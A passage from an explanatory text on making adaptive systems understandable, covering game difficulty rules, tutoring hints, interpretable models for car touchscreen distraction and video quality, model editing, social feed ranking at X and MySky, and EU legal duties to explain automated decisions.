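Players who are told the rule also learn how to trigger it. Someone who knows that the game offers an easier level after four failures might lose on purpose. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the chance of passing each level and the number of failures required. Suppose a player has a 30% chance of passing the normal level on each attempt and a 60% chance of passing the easier one. A player who always tries to win needs 2.9 attempts on average, while one who deliberately loses the first four needs 4 + 1/0.6 ≈ 5.7.

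A player who tries to win needs fewer attempts because honest failures also count towards the four. Losing on purpose saves time only if each deliberate loss takes less than about a third as long as a real attempt. The developer could prevent that by counting only failures in which the player made some progress, and could then explain the rule openly.

Other rules are easier to exploit. The system that Ascarza and colleagues studied gave easier boards to people who had played fewer than 20 rounds in the past week. If the company had explained this to players, a regular player who wanted easier boards could have got them by playing less, the opposite of what the company wanted. When an honest explanation would defeat an adaptation's purpose, the studio can change the rule or keep it secret, though players may work it out by comparing their experiences.

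### Explaining a tutor's decisions to a learner

A tutoring program has more reason than a game to explain its adaptations, because its purpose is to help the learner understand something. In the knowledge-tracing example, the program could give a precise explanation after the student's first correct answer: "One right answer might be a lucky guess. Get the next one right and you'll move on." Both sentences follow from the model, which allows for lucky guesses and would put the student past the threshold after a second correct answer.

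In *Toward personalized XAI* (2021), Conati, Barral and colleagues tested explanations of the hints given by their program, which teaches university students an algorithm. The program gives a hint when it predicts that a student is learning poorly. Students could open explanations of why it had made that prediction and how it had chosen the hint. Those with access to the explanations trusted the hints more, found them more useful and were more willing to use them again. The effect on learning varied with students' personality and cognitive abilities.

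A follow-up by Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' cognitive abilities*, focused on students who score low on conscientiousness and on enjoyment of effortful thinking. These students tended not to engage with the explanations, although they stood to benefit from them. When the researchers redesigned the explanations to draw them in, the students spent more time reading them, understood the hints better and learned more. Unusually, the researchers measured learning as well as people's opinions. The result also suggests that the people who would gain most from the "Why?" link may never open it.

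Learners can exploit a tutor's rules too. In classrooms that used tutoring software, Baker and colleagues (2004) found that students who gamed the system, for example by clicking through hints until the answer appeared, learned less. Gaming was much more strongly linked to poor learning than any other off-task behaviour they studied. A tutor that displays "After three wrong answers, I'll show you the solution" makes gaming easy. It could instead explain what prompted the hint, such as "You've subtracted the smaller digit from the larger one in both columns". Students can check this explanation against their own work, and it doesn't show them a shortcut to the answer.

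## Justifying the model to designers and using it to improve the design

Designers can use a more detailed explanation than the brief reason a player needs for one decision, because they choose how the game works for everyone and can spend an afternoon studying the model. *Gamut*, a study of a tool for exploring models, found that data scientists already tailor explanations to their audience, balancing simplicity against completeness.

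Designers mostly need to know how the model behaves across all players. In case B, one player has a slow connection, but a designer would want to know how many players fail on slow connections, and on which levels. Designers also need to know which features they can change. They can move an awkward jump, which might reduce failures, but they can't change a player's age. Finally, they need to find where the model has learned something absurd, such as treating a fifth failure as a sign that the level is easy.

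### Car touchscreens and drivers' eyes

Using a car's touchscreen takes the driver's eyes off the road, and crash risk rises particularly when a glance lasts more than two seconds. Car makers usually test for this in expensive studies that need a working prototype. Ebel, Lingenfelder and Vogelsang (2023), in *On the Forces of Driver Distraction*, built a model that designers could use earlier. Given a planned series of touches and a driving situation, it predicts whether any glance at the screen will last more than two seconds and how long the driver will look at the screen in total.

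The data came from three months of driving in more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars. The cars logged every touch on the screen, their speed and steering angle, and whether cruise control or steering assistance was on. A camera behind the steering wheel tracked where the driver was looking. The researchers treated touches less than ten seconds apart as one episode. They discarded episodes with missing data and episodes with a passenger, who might have touched the screen. This left 12,142 episodes from 3,046 trips.

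For the long-glance test they used equal numbers of episodes with and without a long glance, so guessing would be right half the time:

| Model | Long glances, accuracy | Total glance time, average error |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing (for time, always the median) | 50.1% | 4.4 seconds |
| Logistic or linear regression | 61.9% | 3.8 seconds |
| Random forest | 67.5% | 2.4 seconds |
| Boosted trees | 67.2% | 2.4 seconds |
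| Neural network | 65.9% | 2.4 seconds |

The forest is wrong about nearly one episode in three, so it is better suited to comparing early designs than to approving a finished one. Its accuracy may also be lower for new drivers. The researchers used ordinary cross-validation, which allows episodes from one car to appear in both the training and test data.

Regression did clearly worse than the forest, partly because it adds up effects separately and so can miss, for instance, that two buttons close together may need only one glance. But the researchers didn't test an additive model with curves and a few interactions, which might have performed closer to the forest.

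They gave two reasons for choosing the forest over the other accurate models. TreeSHAP, which divides a prediction among the features, is fast and exact for forests, and a forest can run in parallel on data from a whole fleet of cars. TreeSHAP also works for boosted trees, so the first reason favors the forest over the neural network but not over boosted trees. Neither reason depends on people being able to understand the forest itself. Designers would see only the SHAP values, so the forest is used as a black box that is convenient to explain.

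The SHAP values showed these patterns for long glances:

| Feature | Predicted chance of a long glance | Can a screen designer change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of touches | Rises with more touches | Yes, by shortening tasks |
| Distance between touches | Rises up to about 200 pixels, then levels off | Yes |
| Lists | Higher | Yes |
| Apple CarPlay and Android Auto | Higher | Only partly |
| Fixed bar at the bottom of the screen | Lower | Yes |
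| Cruise control or steering assistance on | Higher | No |
| Speed | Higher below 50 km/h, lower above 125 km/h | No |

A designer can still use the last two rows, for instance by offering fewer options while cruise control is on. The effect of speed is also a good example of why it helps to predict two quantities. At high speed, long glances are less likely, but the predicted total glance time goes up. Ebel and colleagues suggest that drivers take shorter glances, so they need more of them. A designer who looked only at long glances might have concluded that drivers give the screen the least attention on a motorway.

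Explanations of single episodes can help designers with a particular layout. In one episode, the driver tapped the screen 13 times at 70 km/h with cruise control on. Based on those facts alone, the model would have predicted about 13 seconds of looking at the screen. It predicted about 7 because all the taps were close together on the fixed bar. Designers can also enter imaginary episodes and see how the prediction changes.

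Some of the attributions are harder to use because the features overlap. The number of touches is the total of taps, drags and multi-finger gestures, so a designer can't add a tap without adding a touch. Each feature's attribution therefore depends partly on how the method divides credit among the overlapping features.

### Video quality

Video services similarly want to know how viewers would rate a session, usually from 1 to 5, without asking them each time. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has a standard for estimating this score, called ITU-T P.1203. According to Wehner, Seufert and colleagues in *Explainable Data-Driven QoE Modelling with XAI*, 75% of the score comes from a model that experts built by hand and 25% from a random forest. If the hand-built model gives 3.6 and the forest gives 2.8, the combined score is 3.4.

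The forest is public. ITU (2016) attached all 20 of its trees to the standard, and ITU (2019) lists inputs with clear meanings, such as the total length of the pauses in playback. Even so, Wehner and colleagues note that it isn't obvious how the forest reaches its score. But its 25% weight limits the damage an odd prediction can do, because the forest can move the combined score by at most one point on a five-point scale. A game could limit a black box's influence in the same way. The ITU has continued to use forests, and ITU (2025) describes one that scores the quality of video calls.

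Wehner and colleagues tested interpretable replacements on 2,571 sessions from five public databases. The models used five features that experts consider important: the bitrate (the amount of data per second, which affects how sharp the picture is), the initial delay, the number and total length of pauses, and the number of changes in picture quality.

| Model | Typical error, in rating points |
|---|---|
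| Boosted trees | 0.23 |
| Random forest | 0.27 |
| Explainable boosting machine (EBM) | 0.42 |
| Neural network | 0.46 |
| Additive model built from neural networks | 0.50 |
| P.1203 | 0.61 |
| Decision tree | 0.63 |

The paper calls the loss of accuracy from using interpretable models minor, although the EBM's error is more than 50% larger than the forest's. Neither description is reliable, because the researchers tested the models on the sessions they had trained them on. A forest can nearly memorise its training data, so its advantage might be much smaller on new videos. The comparison is also unfair to P.1203, which the researchers didn't refit to these sessions.

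The additive models' curves are more useful to a designer than the error figures. Bitrate had the strongest effect, and long pauses lowered ratings, but the initial delay hardly mattered. One model's bitrate curve was close to logarithmic, so going from 1 to 2 megabits per second improves the rating about as much as going from 4 to 8. If the relation is causal, a service with limited capacity should give it to the viewers with the worst picture quality. Seufert and Wehner, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Quality of Experience Modelling*, suggest that providers add such curves to their monitoring dashboards.

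The curves also exposed mistakes in the models. When the researchers trained a model on one database of only 112 sessions, longer pauses slightly raised the predicted rating. Even on the combined data, the EBM's downward curve for pauses changed direction at extreme values, where the model was fitting a few unusual sessions. Fitting those sessions would lower the EBM's measured error, but a designer looking at the curve would see that something was wrong. SHAP plots of the boosted trees showed the same broad trends, but the researchers found their scattered values hard to interpret precisely.

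### Changing a model by hand

A designer who finds an absurd pattern in an additive model can edit the model directly. In the puzzle game's model, four failures add 1.4 to the log-odds that the level is too hard. Suppose the curve drops to 0.8 at five failures, because an earlier version of the game gave a hint after the fifth failure and players then found the level easier. In case A, the model predicts a probability of 0.76 after four failures, and the game makes the level easier. After a fifth, the prediction would fall to 0.63, and the game would undo that change even though the player had just failed again.

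The designer could raise the value at five failures to 1.4, so that the fifth failure makes no difference, or require that the curve never fall. The usual method for the second option makes the smallest change needed by averaging the values that break this rule, weighted by the number of cases behind each. If 60 players had failed four times and 20 had failed five times, both values would become 1.25. The prediction in case A would then be 0.73 after either number of failures, and in case B the game would still leave the level unchanged.

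*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale et al., 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for this kind of editing. Users select part of a curve and flatten it, smooth it, make it only rise or only fall, or delete its effect. In one example, a doctor and three researchers edited a model that predicts whether patients will die of pneumonia. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, probably because they get treatment sooner. Using the model to decide whom to admit to hospital could have denied these patients the care that had kept them alive, so the team removed the effect of asthma. The hint after the fifth failure would make the puzzle game's model misleading in the same way.

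The model also predicted about the same risk for patients over 100 as for people 30 years younger. The team raised the older patients' risk to match that of slightly younger patients, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. But the edit affected only 28 of the 5,000 training cases loaded into GAM Changer, and it turned two correct predictions into false alarms. The tool also showed that women were over-represented among those affected. An edit can barely change overall accuracy and still noticeably affect a small group, such as players on slow connections.

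An engineer can also force a curve to only rise or only fall during training. The software library InterpretML supports this, but *ebm*, a guide to using EBMs in R, recommends applying the constraint afterwards. A constraint during training may push the unwanted pattern into a related feature, where people are less likely to look for it. Removing a feature and retraining can have the same result. For example, if the designer removes idle time, the curve for failures may absorb whatever the two features had in common.

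In a Bayesian network, the designer edits a probability table. Suppose they redesign a level and now believe that only 20% of players will find it too hard, down from 40%. When a player fails repeatedly and the quality of their connection is unknown, the probability that the level is too hard is now 0.56 instead of 0.77, so the game no longer makes it easier. If the connection is known to be good, the probability is 0.67, which is just high enough for the game to still make the level easier. One edit can therefore change some decisions and not others, and the designer has to recalculate to find out which.

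A forest is much harder to edit because each feature's effect is spread over hundreds of trees. A team normally has to retrain the forest or add a separate rule that overrides it.

Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a loan model. All had seen patterns in their own work that made no sense, and most already dealt with them by removing features, retraining or correcting curves with their own code. Two had to fix such patterns because lenders must explain refusals to applicants. Editing changes the model itself rather than just giving applicants a tidier post-hoc explanation, so the new explanation is still faithful.

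The seven participants disagreed about when an edit is justified. The loan model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five participants thought this made sense because these applicants may have little experience of repaying loans, but two of the five raised the scores anyway. One of them said the model shouldn't penalize people for having no debt. Another participant preferred to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern, because that seemed more objective. GAM Changer records every edit and lets users explain and reverse it, so colleagues can at least see where a curve reflects someone's judgement rather than the data.

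### Rules from a neural network

Designers can also use a neural network to suggest rules, then build only the rules into the product. *Constrained Multimodal Neural Networks for Interpretable Adaptation Rule Extraction in Game-Based Learning* (Tato and Nkambou, 2026) applies this approach to *LesDilemmes*, a game that teaches moral reasoning to people aged 8 to 18. Players respond to dilemmas, explain their choices and judge the answers of five characters, who reason at levels from 1 (obeying authority) to 5 (the most advanced).

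The researchers recorded 29 players on nine dilemmas each. They trained a network to predict whether a player's reasoning was above level 3, using facial expressions, opinions of the characters and which character the player visited first. They didn't allow negative weights, so that a larger weight would mean a more influential input. The weights don't supply cut-offs, so the researchers trained a decision tree on the same data to find them. The adaptive version of the game used five main rules:

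| When | The game responds with | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The player's expression is negative | Cheerful music | Network |
| The player's expression is neutral or positive | Soft background music | Network |
| The player skips the level 2 or level 5 character | A requirement to visit the remaining characters | Network |
| The player agrees with a character who reasons at a higher level | A smile and thumbs-up from the character | Experts |
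| The player reasons below level 4 | Encouragement and guidance | Experts |

A teacher could read and dispute any of these rules, which is an advantage over an opaque controller. It is unclear whether the data support the rules, because the network was right 65% to 70% of the time and its weights varied greatly between training runs. In three runs, the weight for the player's opinion of the level 1 character was 0.94, 0.19 and 0. Tato and Nkambou averaged 20 runs, which gives a steadier number but doesn't show which run, if any, describes the players correctly.

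Players of the adaptive version improved by 0.79 levels on average, compared with 0.33 for the original version (p = 0.058). But the 15 players of the adaptive version started lower, at 1.70 compared with 2.18, and both groups finished at about 2.5. The original group was also older on average, so the larger gain may be due to differences between the groups. Players of the adaptive version did show more positive expressions and less anger and disgust. Since the adaptive version combined all the rules, the comparison can't show whether the network's rules added anything to the experts' rules.

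The rules also go beyond the network's results. In the network, emotions help predict reasoning, but people supplied the idea that cheerful music would improve reasoning.

### Why a redesign still needs a test

The same gap affects the car study. Suppose drivers mostly use lists to choose destinations and buttons to change the volume. Choosing a destination leads to a long glance 60% of the time and changing the volume 30% of the time, whichever control the driver uses. If 80% of list episodes and 20% of button episodes involve destinations, long glances will occur in 54% of list episodes and 36% of button episodes. A model without the driver's task as an input would correctly predict more long glances for lists, but replacing every list with buttons wouldn't reduce the number of long glances.

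Ebel and colleagues say that their explanations don't imply causality. But some of their results, including those on speed and the distance between touches, agree with earlier studies. There was much less research to compare with their findings on individual screen elements, the findings a designer would most like to act on.

Researchers often mistake explanations of a model for evidence about the world, for example about what customers want. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found this mistake in 42.5% of them. The share was 16.1% in leading journals.

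To find out how often explanations misrepresent the effects of features, researchers created 81 datasets in which they knew the true effects. They trained an accurate model on each dataset and compared its SHAP and LIME explanations with those effects. On average, both methods did well at identifying the direction of effects and ranking their strength. But they did badly on some datasets, and LIME's directions were sometimes little better than chance. Correlation between features was the main property of the data that made explanations less accurate. Equally accurate models could also give very different explanations. In one dataset, the same feature ranked first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another.

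A team can check an explanation with little extra work by training about ten models of similar accuracy and comparing their explanations. In the simulations, agreement between the explanations was a good sign that the ranking of features was right (a correlation of 0.79 for SHAP), but a much weaker sign that the directions of their effects were right (0.33). The check also can't detect a cause that is missing from the data. The simulations didn't test for this, because the outcome depended only on recorded features and random noise. In the list example, all ten explanations would show lists as worse, because none of the models has data on the driver's task.

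Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations should suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. For a screen or a game, the natural method is a randomised experiment. If the car maker expects a new list design to reduce long glances from 54% to 49% of episodes, it needs about 1,600 independent episodes with each design to detect the difference, and more if many come from the same drivers. The test fleet recorded over 12,000 usable episodes in three months, so the experiment is feasible, although the team should first test any design that might be dangerous in a simulator. The model helps the team choose which of many possible changes to test.

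### Charts that win too much trust

Even experts can misread the charts. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They had hidden common faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average. This produced a sharp spike at 38 in the chart for age. Only four of the 11 questioned it. One participant said it "makes sense" that age 38 seemed to have the greatest positive influence.

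On average, participants found 2.5 of the six issues, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Some saw normal charts, and others saw charts relabeled so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the relabeled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but just as willing to deploy it. Across the survey, about two thirds leaned towards deployment. Fewer than 6% could accurately say what the score on any of the charts meant, and about half didn't understand it at all.

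The survey also provides some of the best evidence for interpretable models. Half the participants saw charts of an additive model, and the others saw SHAP charts of boosted trees with nearly the same accuracy. Those who saw the additive model's charts answered more questions correctly and found the task less demanding. They were also more sceptical of the model when the labels were wrong. Participants with more machine learning experience were more cautious about deployment.

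Not all practitioners trust explanation tools. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) reports on 42 interviews in which some practitioners said the explanations didn't always make sense and seemed to get worse as models grew. Only one had used explanations in a live product to increase trust. Several found the output hard to explain to users and managers without technical knowledge, a group that probably includes many game designers.

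A studio can test its reviewers as Kaur and colleagues did. Before a review, an engineer could plant a fault in a copy of the data, such as by replacing missing input delays with the average delay. If the designers approve the resulting chart, their approval of the real one is weak evidence that it is sound. It may also help to have them sketch the curve they expect before they see the model's, much as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people price an apartment before seeing a prediction. A designer who has drawn a line that rises with every failure is more likely to ask why the model's line drops at five failures.

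## Social media feeds: opaque rankers, visible controls and legal duties to explain

A social feed ranks posts using a long record of what someone has liked, replied to, opened or lingered on. Nobody could sketch in advance what that record should imply for the next post, as a designer can sketch the expected failure curve for the puzzle game with its three inputs. The largest platforms rank posts with neural networks and explain little about the results, but they increasingly give users ways to change them. European law imposes some duties to explain, and it gives users of the largest platforms the right to a feed that doesn't use a profile of them.

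### How X ranks a post

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the software behind its "For You" feed. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Elon Musk promised on January 10, 2026 to release the code within seven days and to update it every month. The code is in x-algorithm, a public repository owned by SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok language models.

X describes the steps as they stood on May 15, 2026. The software first loads the user's recent actions and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from followed accounts, and others come from a search of the whole platform, which engineers call retrieval. For the search, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers $u$, and another turns each post into a list $p$ of the same length. The match between them is

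$$s = u_1p_1 + u_2p_2 + \dots + u_dp_d,$$

and the posts with the highest $s$ become candidates. This design is called a two-tower model. The individual numbers have no assigned meaning, so reading them would not show why a post matched.

Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked accounts or containing muted words. Next, a transformer, the kind of neural network used in chatbots, reads the user's history alongside each remaining post and predicts the probability of 15 actions. The user might like the post, reply to it, share it, linger on it or follow its author. They might also mark it "not interested", report it, or block or mute its author. The post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities:

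$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{15} w_i\,P(\text{action}_i)$$

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The software lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, adjusts those of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and selects the posts with the highest scores. A final filter removes deleted, spam and violent posts.

The following example uses invented weights and probabilities for only three of the actions. One candidate is a photo of a garden and the other is a provocative political post:

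| Action | Weight | Garden photo | Political post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 10%, adds 0.10 | 4%, adds 0.04 |
| Reply | 10 | 1%, adds 0.10 | 5%, adds 0.50 |
| Report | −100 | 0.05%, subtracts 0.05 | 0.2%, subtracts 0.20 |
| Score | | 0.15 | 0.34 |

The political post ranks first. If the company lowered the weight on replies from 10 to 3, the photo would score 0.08 and the political post −0.01, so the photo would rank first. The order changes at a weight of 5.25. The transformer's predictions stay the same throughout, so which post the user sees first depends on the weight the company gives replies.

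### What a reader of the code can't see

X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature", meaning inputs that a person designed, such as a count of an author's recent replies. The transformer is supposed to learn relevance from users' actions alone. People still chose the filters, the weights and the penalty for repeated authors. The May release also loads engagement counts, language codes and information about mutual follows, though X doesn't make clear which of these, if any, the transformer uses.

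The system that Twitter published in 2023 had hundreds of hand-engineered features, according to Hello AI, a newsletter. Its weights were also public, at about −369 for a report and +75 for a reply that the post's author engaged with. Anyone could therefore calculate that a rise of one percentage point in the chance of a report cancelled a rise of nearly five points in the chance of such a reply. X's 2026 description gives the formula and the signs of some weights, but no values. The older system was hard to interpret too, because its predictions also came from a neural network.

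The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* quotes researcher Gregor Wiedemann, who considers X's 2026 code less transparent than it first appears. Wiedemann says that earlier versions directly revealed a preference for Musk's posts and measurements favouring Republican posts over Democratic ones. If the new system had a similar bias, it could be in the trained transformer, where reading the code would not reveal it.

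The first release contained what X (2026) called "example code" for the transformer. In May, X added a trained "mini" model with two layers, so outside researchers can run retrieval and ranking from start to finish. They can check how the parts fit together, but the small model may rank a particular post quite differently from the live one.

| Step | What X's description shows | What it leaves out |
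|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The two-tower design | The meaning of the numbers it compares |
| Prediction | The 15 actions and the transformer's design | The full-size trained model |
| Weighted sum | The formula and the signs of some weights | The size of every weight |
| Filters | Rules for blocked accounts, muted words and old posts | Exact cut-offs, such as how old is too old |

The weights are a black box only because they are secret. They are at most a short list of numbers, and a reader who had them could check the last calculation by hand. The transformer would remain a black box even if X published all of it, because it is too complicated to understand.

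X could also use the weights to explain the final step exactly to users, without LIME or SHAP, because a sum already shows what each term contributed. In the invented example, the message could be "This post is first mainly because we think you may reply." That message would be faithful but would not explain why the model predicted a reply.

The transformer compares each candidate post with the user's history but not with the other candidates, so a post's predictions don't depend on which posts accompany it. X wanted consistent scores that it could store and reuse. The design also helps engineers test the model, because if they change one past action and a post's probability changes, they know that no other candidate caused it. The post's final position is harder to explain because it also depends on the competing posts and on the penalty for repeated authors.

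### Why platforms accept opacity

X's own reason for not using manual features is that engineers have fewer data pipelines to build and maintain. A transformer can also pick up patterns in long histories that manual features would miss, and even a tiny gain in accuracy matters at X's scale.

Platforms also change their systems often. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes several models working together, with inputs that change frequently. People would have to keep rereading an interpretable replacement as it changed, and a detailed explanation of it might be wrong within a month.

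Platforms have a separate reason to hide the ranking weights from the public, though not from a regulator. If posters knew that replies counted ten times as much as likes, many would write posts to provoke replies, much as a player who knows how a game sets its difficulty can fail on purpose to get an easier level. This reason has no bearing on whether a transformer should make the predictions.

Critics of social feeds often object more to the ranking's goal than to its opacity. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, connect ranking by engagement (likes, replies and other activity) with the platforms' business models. A platform could pursue a different goal with the same opaque network by changing the weights, or it could replace the network with a model as readable as Electronic Arts' table and still reward outrage.

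### MySky's visible settings

MySky is an attempt to make more of the ranking visible. Researchers at UC Berkeley and Georgetown University run it on Bluesky, a smaller social network where anyone can offer a feed. Users can see and set every stage of the ranking, according to *MySky*, published in September 2026 by AT Protocol, the project behind Bluesky's underlying technology.

The settings panel pictured in DiResta and Kramer's article lists the sources of posts at the top. In the picture, 30% of posts come from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked before, and 25% from popular posts. Raising one share lowers the others. The user can also choose how far back to look, from a few hours to a week.

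The next group of settings controls ranking. Each post gets one score for how likely the user is to engage with it and another for how constructive it is. The two scores have equal weight by default. The user can also adjust a slider for politics and penalise repeated authors and topics.

Suppose MySky multiplies each of a post's scores by its weight and adds the results. In an invented example, one post scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, and another scores 0.4 and 0.7. With equal weights, the totals are 0.50 and 0.55, so the more constructive post comes first. If the user raises the engagement weight to 0.6 and lowers the constructiveness weight to 0.4, the totals become 0.56 and 0.52, and the more engaging post comes first. MySky's "Why Am I Seeing This?" panel shows where a post came from and how each component affected its position, whereas X also uses a weighted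 sum but doesn't show its users this breakdown.

The claim in AT Protocol's article that "nothing is opaque" in this ranking is fair for the weights but not for the scores. The engagement score comes from a two-tower model, like X's retrieval system. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains that the constructiveness score builds on classifiers from Perspective, a Google service that rates text. The constructiveness score rises with signs of reasoning, curiosity and respect, and falls with signs of scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity. A user can learn that a post scored 0.7 for constructiveness but not which words produced that score.

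MySky's code is open, so researchers can study the engagement model and run it themselves. This removes much of the secrecy, but the underlying models are still too complex for all but a few people to follow. The project has built a readable rule on top of them, the same arrangement as a puzzle game with a visible threshold and a neural network behind it.

Ranking by constructiveness has experimental support. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to re-rank Facebook, Reddit and X feeds during and after the 2024 American election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings for up to six months. On average, the alternatives reduced a measure of hostility between political sides by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank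 by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The effect is small, but that gap has grown by an average of only 0.6 points a year in recent decades.

Two of the five rankings reduced hostility significantly when the researchers tested them individually. One promoted posts likely to connect people across divisions and demoted toxic ones, and the other added news. Promoting the connecting posts alone had no significant effect. Participants spent about 0.4 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.3 more on X. They reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being didn't change detectably.

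The researchers chose the rankings, and participants didn't know which one they had. The trial therefore provides evidence about what a feed should promote, but not about whether sliders or explanations help anyone. People who move MySky's sliders may choose settings that nobody in the trial received.

There is little evidence about how people use those settings. *GreenEarth is now MySky* (Stray, 2026) reports that MySky had more than 60,000 daily users in August, but not how many of them had changed a setting. According to Knight Lab's *Bluesky*, the network had over 44 million users in May, so MySky's daily audience was about 0.14% of that total. This percentage understates MySky's share of Bluesky's daily users, because many people with Bluesky accounts don't visit every day.

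Another Bluesky feed, "For You", works without a neural network. An independent developer runs it from a gaming computer at home for about $30 a month, and Willison, a software developer and blogger, reports that around 72,000 people use it. It recommends posts that are being liked by people who like the same posts as you. A user can understand this rule without seeing a panel, but would need everyone else's likes to check a recommendation. The feed's popularity shows that many people will choose a feed with a simple rule, though not that it predicts as well as X's transformer.

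### Requests in plain words

Meta's new controls let users describe what they want to see, but don't show them how the ranking works. On Threads, its text-based network, a user can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something. Meta (2026) says the request changes the user's feed for three days, and that other people can repost it to apply it to their own feeds.

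In October 2026 the company extended the idea to Facebook. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a tool that lets users add or remove topics from the interests the system has inferred, or type a request to a chatbot. The tool covers the main feed and short videos, and updates recommendations immediately. When someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about it. This helps distinguish a dislike of the topic from a dislike of the author, which the older button couldn't do.

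Language models interpret users' requests, and Facebook combines them with its existing signals. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, describes how the two could conflict. Someone whose friend is waiting for medical results may read about an illness for two weeks, then keep seeing posts about it after the results turn out well. If the reader asks for less of it and then opens one related article, it is unclear which signal will affect the feed more.

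Under the invented weights, a user's request could lose its effect. Suppose a platform responded to "show me fewer political posts" by deducting 0.25 from each political post's score. The political post would fall from 0.34 to 0.09, below the garden photo at 0.15. If the user then replied to another political post, the model might raise the estimated chance of a reply from 5% to 7%. This would add 0.20 to the political post's score and return it to the top at 0.29, perhaps within an hour of the request.

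X's muted-words filter removes matching posts before the transformer scores them, so the model's predictions cannot restore them. The filter is crude because it misses posts that discuss the subject in other words, but users can know in advance exactly what it will do.

### Whether control can replace explanation

For someone who only wants a different feed, a good control may be more useful than an explanation. The reader in Trattner's example needs the posts about illness to stop, and doesn't need to know how Facebook inferred the interest. Moving a slider also takes less effort than reading an explanation.

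Controls can also teach users how a feed is ranked. A MySky user can test the ranking by raising the weight on constructiveness and watching the feed change, but this works only if the effect is quick and visible. On Facebook, recommendations also respond to the user's latest behaviour, so the user can't be sure what caused a change.

But people need to know what to correct. In the invented example, the ranker counts angry and friendly replies equally, so someone who argues with political posts will see more of them. If they believe the platform is promoting one side, they may block accounts one by one without changing the habit that drives the ranking. A short explanation, such as "You often reply to posts like this", would help them see what to change.

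A control may also do less than users believe. Believing that software adapts can itself have a placebo effect, so satisfaction with a chatbot that accepts requests is weak evidence that the chatbot follows them. Trattner proposes better tests, which check whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed time, whether "show less" reduces a topic's frequency compared with a suitable baseline, and whether people understand what replaces it. Anyone could run these tests without access to the model.

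Trattner wants an explicit removal to last for a stated period unless the user changes it. The feed could keep adapting its response to softer requests. This division seems sensible, and it would make part of an opaque feed predictable. For example, a setting labelled "You won't see recommended posts on this topic for 30 days" would give users control and accurately describe how the system will behave.

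Even then, a control helps only the people who use it. The default settings still have most of the influence, as Trattner stresses, and as DiResta and Kramer do too. A journalist who wants to know whether X favours one party, or a poster who wants to know why their audience vanished, can't find out by adjusting their own feed. They need information about how other people's feeds are ranked, which requires the platform to publish data, give researchers access, or answer to a regulator.

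### What European law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms. They must explain in plain language the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options for changing the parameters. If a platform offers several ways of ordering posts, users must be able to switch between them easily in the part of the interface where the posts appear.

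A company can explain its feed ranking with a general description. For example, "We rank posts by how likely you are to like, reply to or share them" names the criteria but doesn't give their weights or explain why a particular post is at the top of one person's feed. How much detail about relative importance is enough to meet a legal duty to explain is debatable. A company can write such a description as easily for a transformer as for a three-question decision tree.

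Article 38 applies only to very large platforms and search engines, defined as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender, they must offer at least one version that doesn't use profiling. In practice this is often a chronological feed, which is about as interpretable as a ranking can be because users can check every position by looking at the times. But the article doesn't require chronological order, so a neural network that ranked posts by their predicted popularity with everyone could also comply, provided it used no profile of the individual.

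Anyone can follow a chronological ranking, but it may still be a poor way to choose posts. DiResta and Kramer point out that the people who post most often dominate such a feed, and that it makes interesting strangers harder to find. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which returning to a chronological feed had no effect on polarisation.

The EU's data protection law gives individuals a stronger right to an explanation, but for more serious decisions. Case C-203/22, decided on February 27, 2025, concerned a mobile phone company in Austria that refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice held that people in this position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.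 The court suggested that it could be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

A company can't refuse to explain just because its method is a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The explanation must also describe what was "actually applied", so a plausible explanation that cites the wrong features isn't enough. The judgment therefore requires something close to faithfulness, but not an interpretable model, since a company can compute a counterfactual for a black box by changing an input and running the model again.

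This right covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and a refused contract qualified. It almost certainly would not cover the position of one post in a feed or an easier level in a puzzle game.

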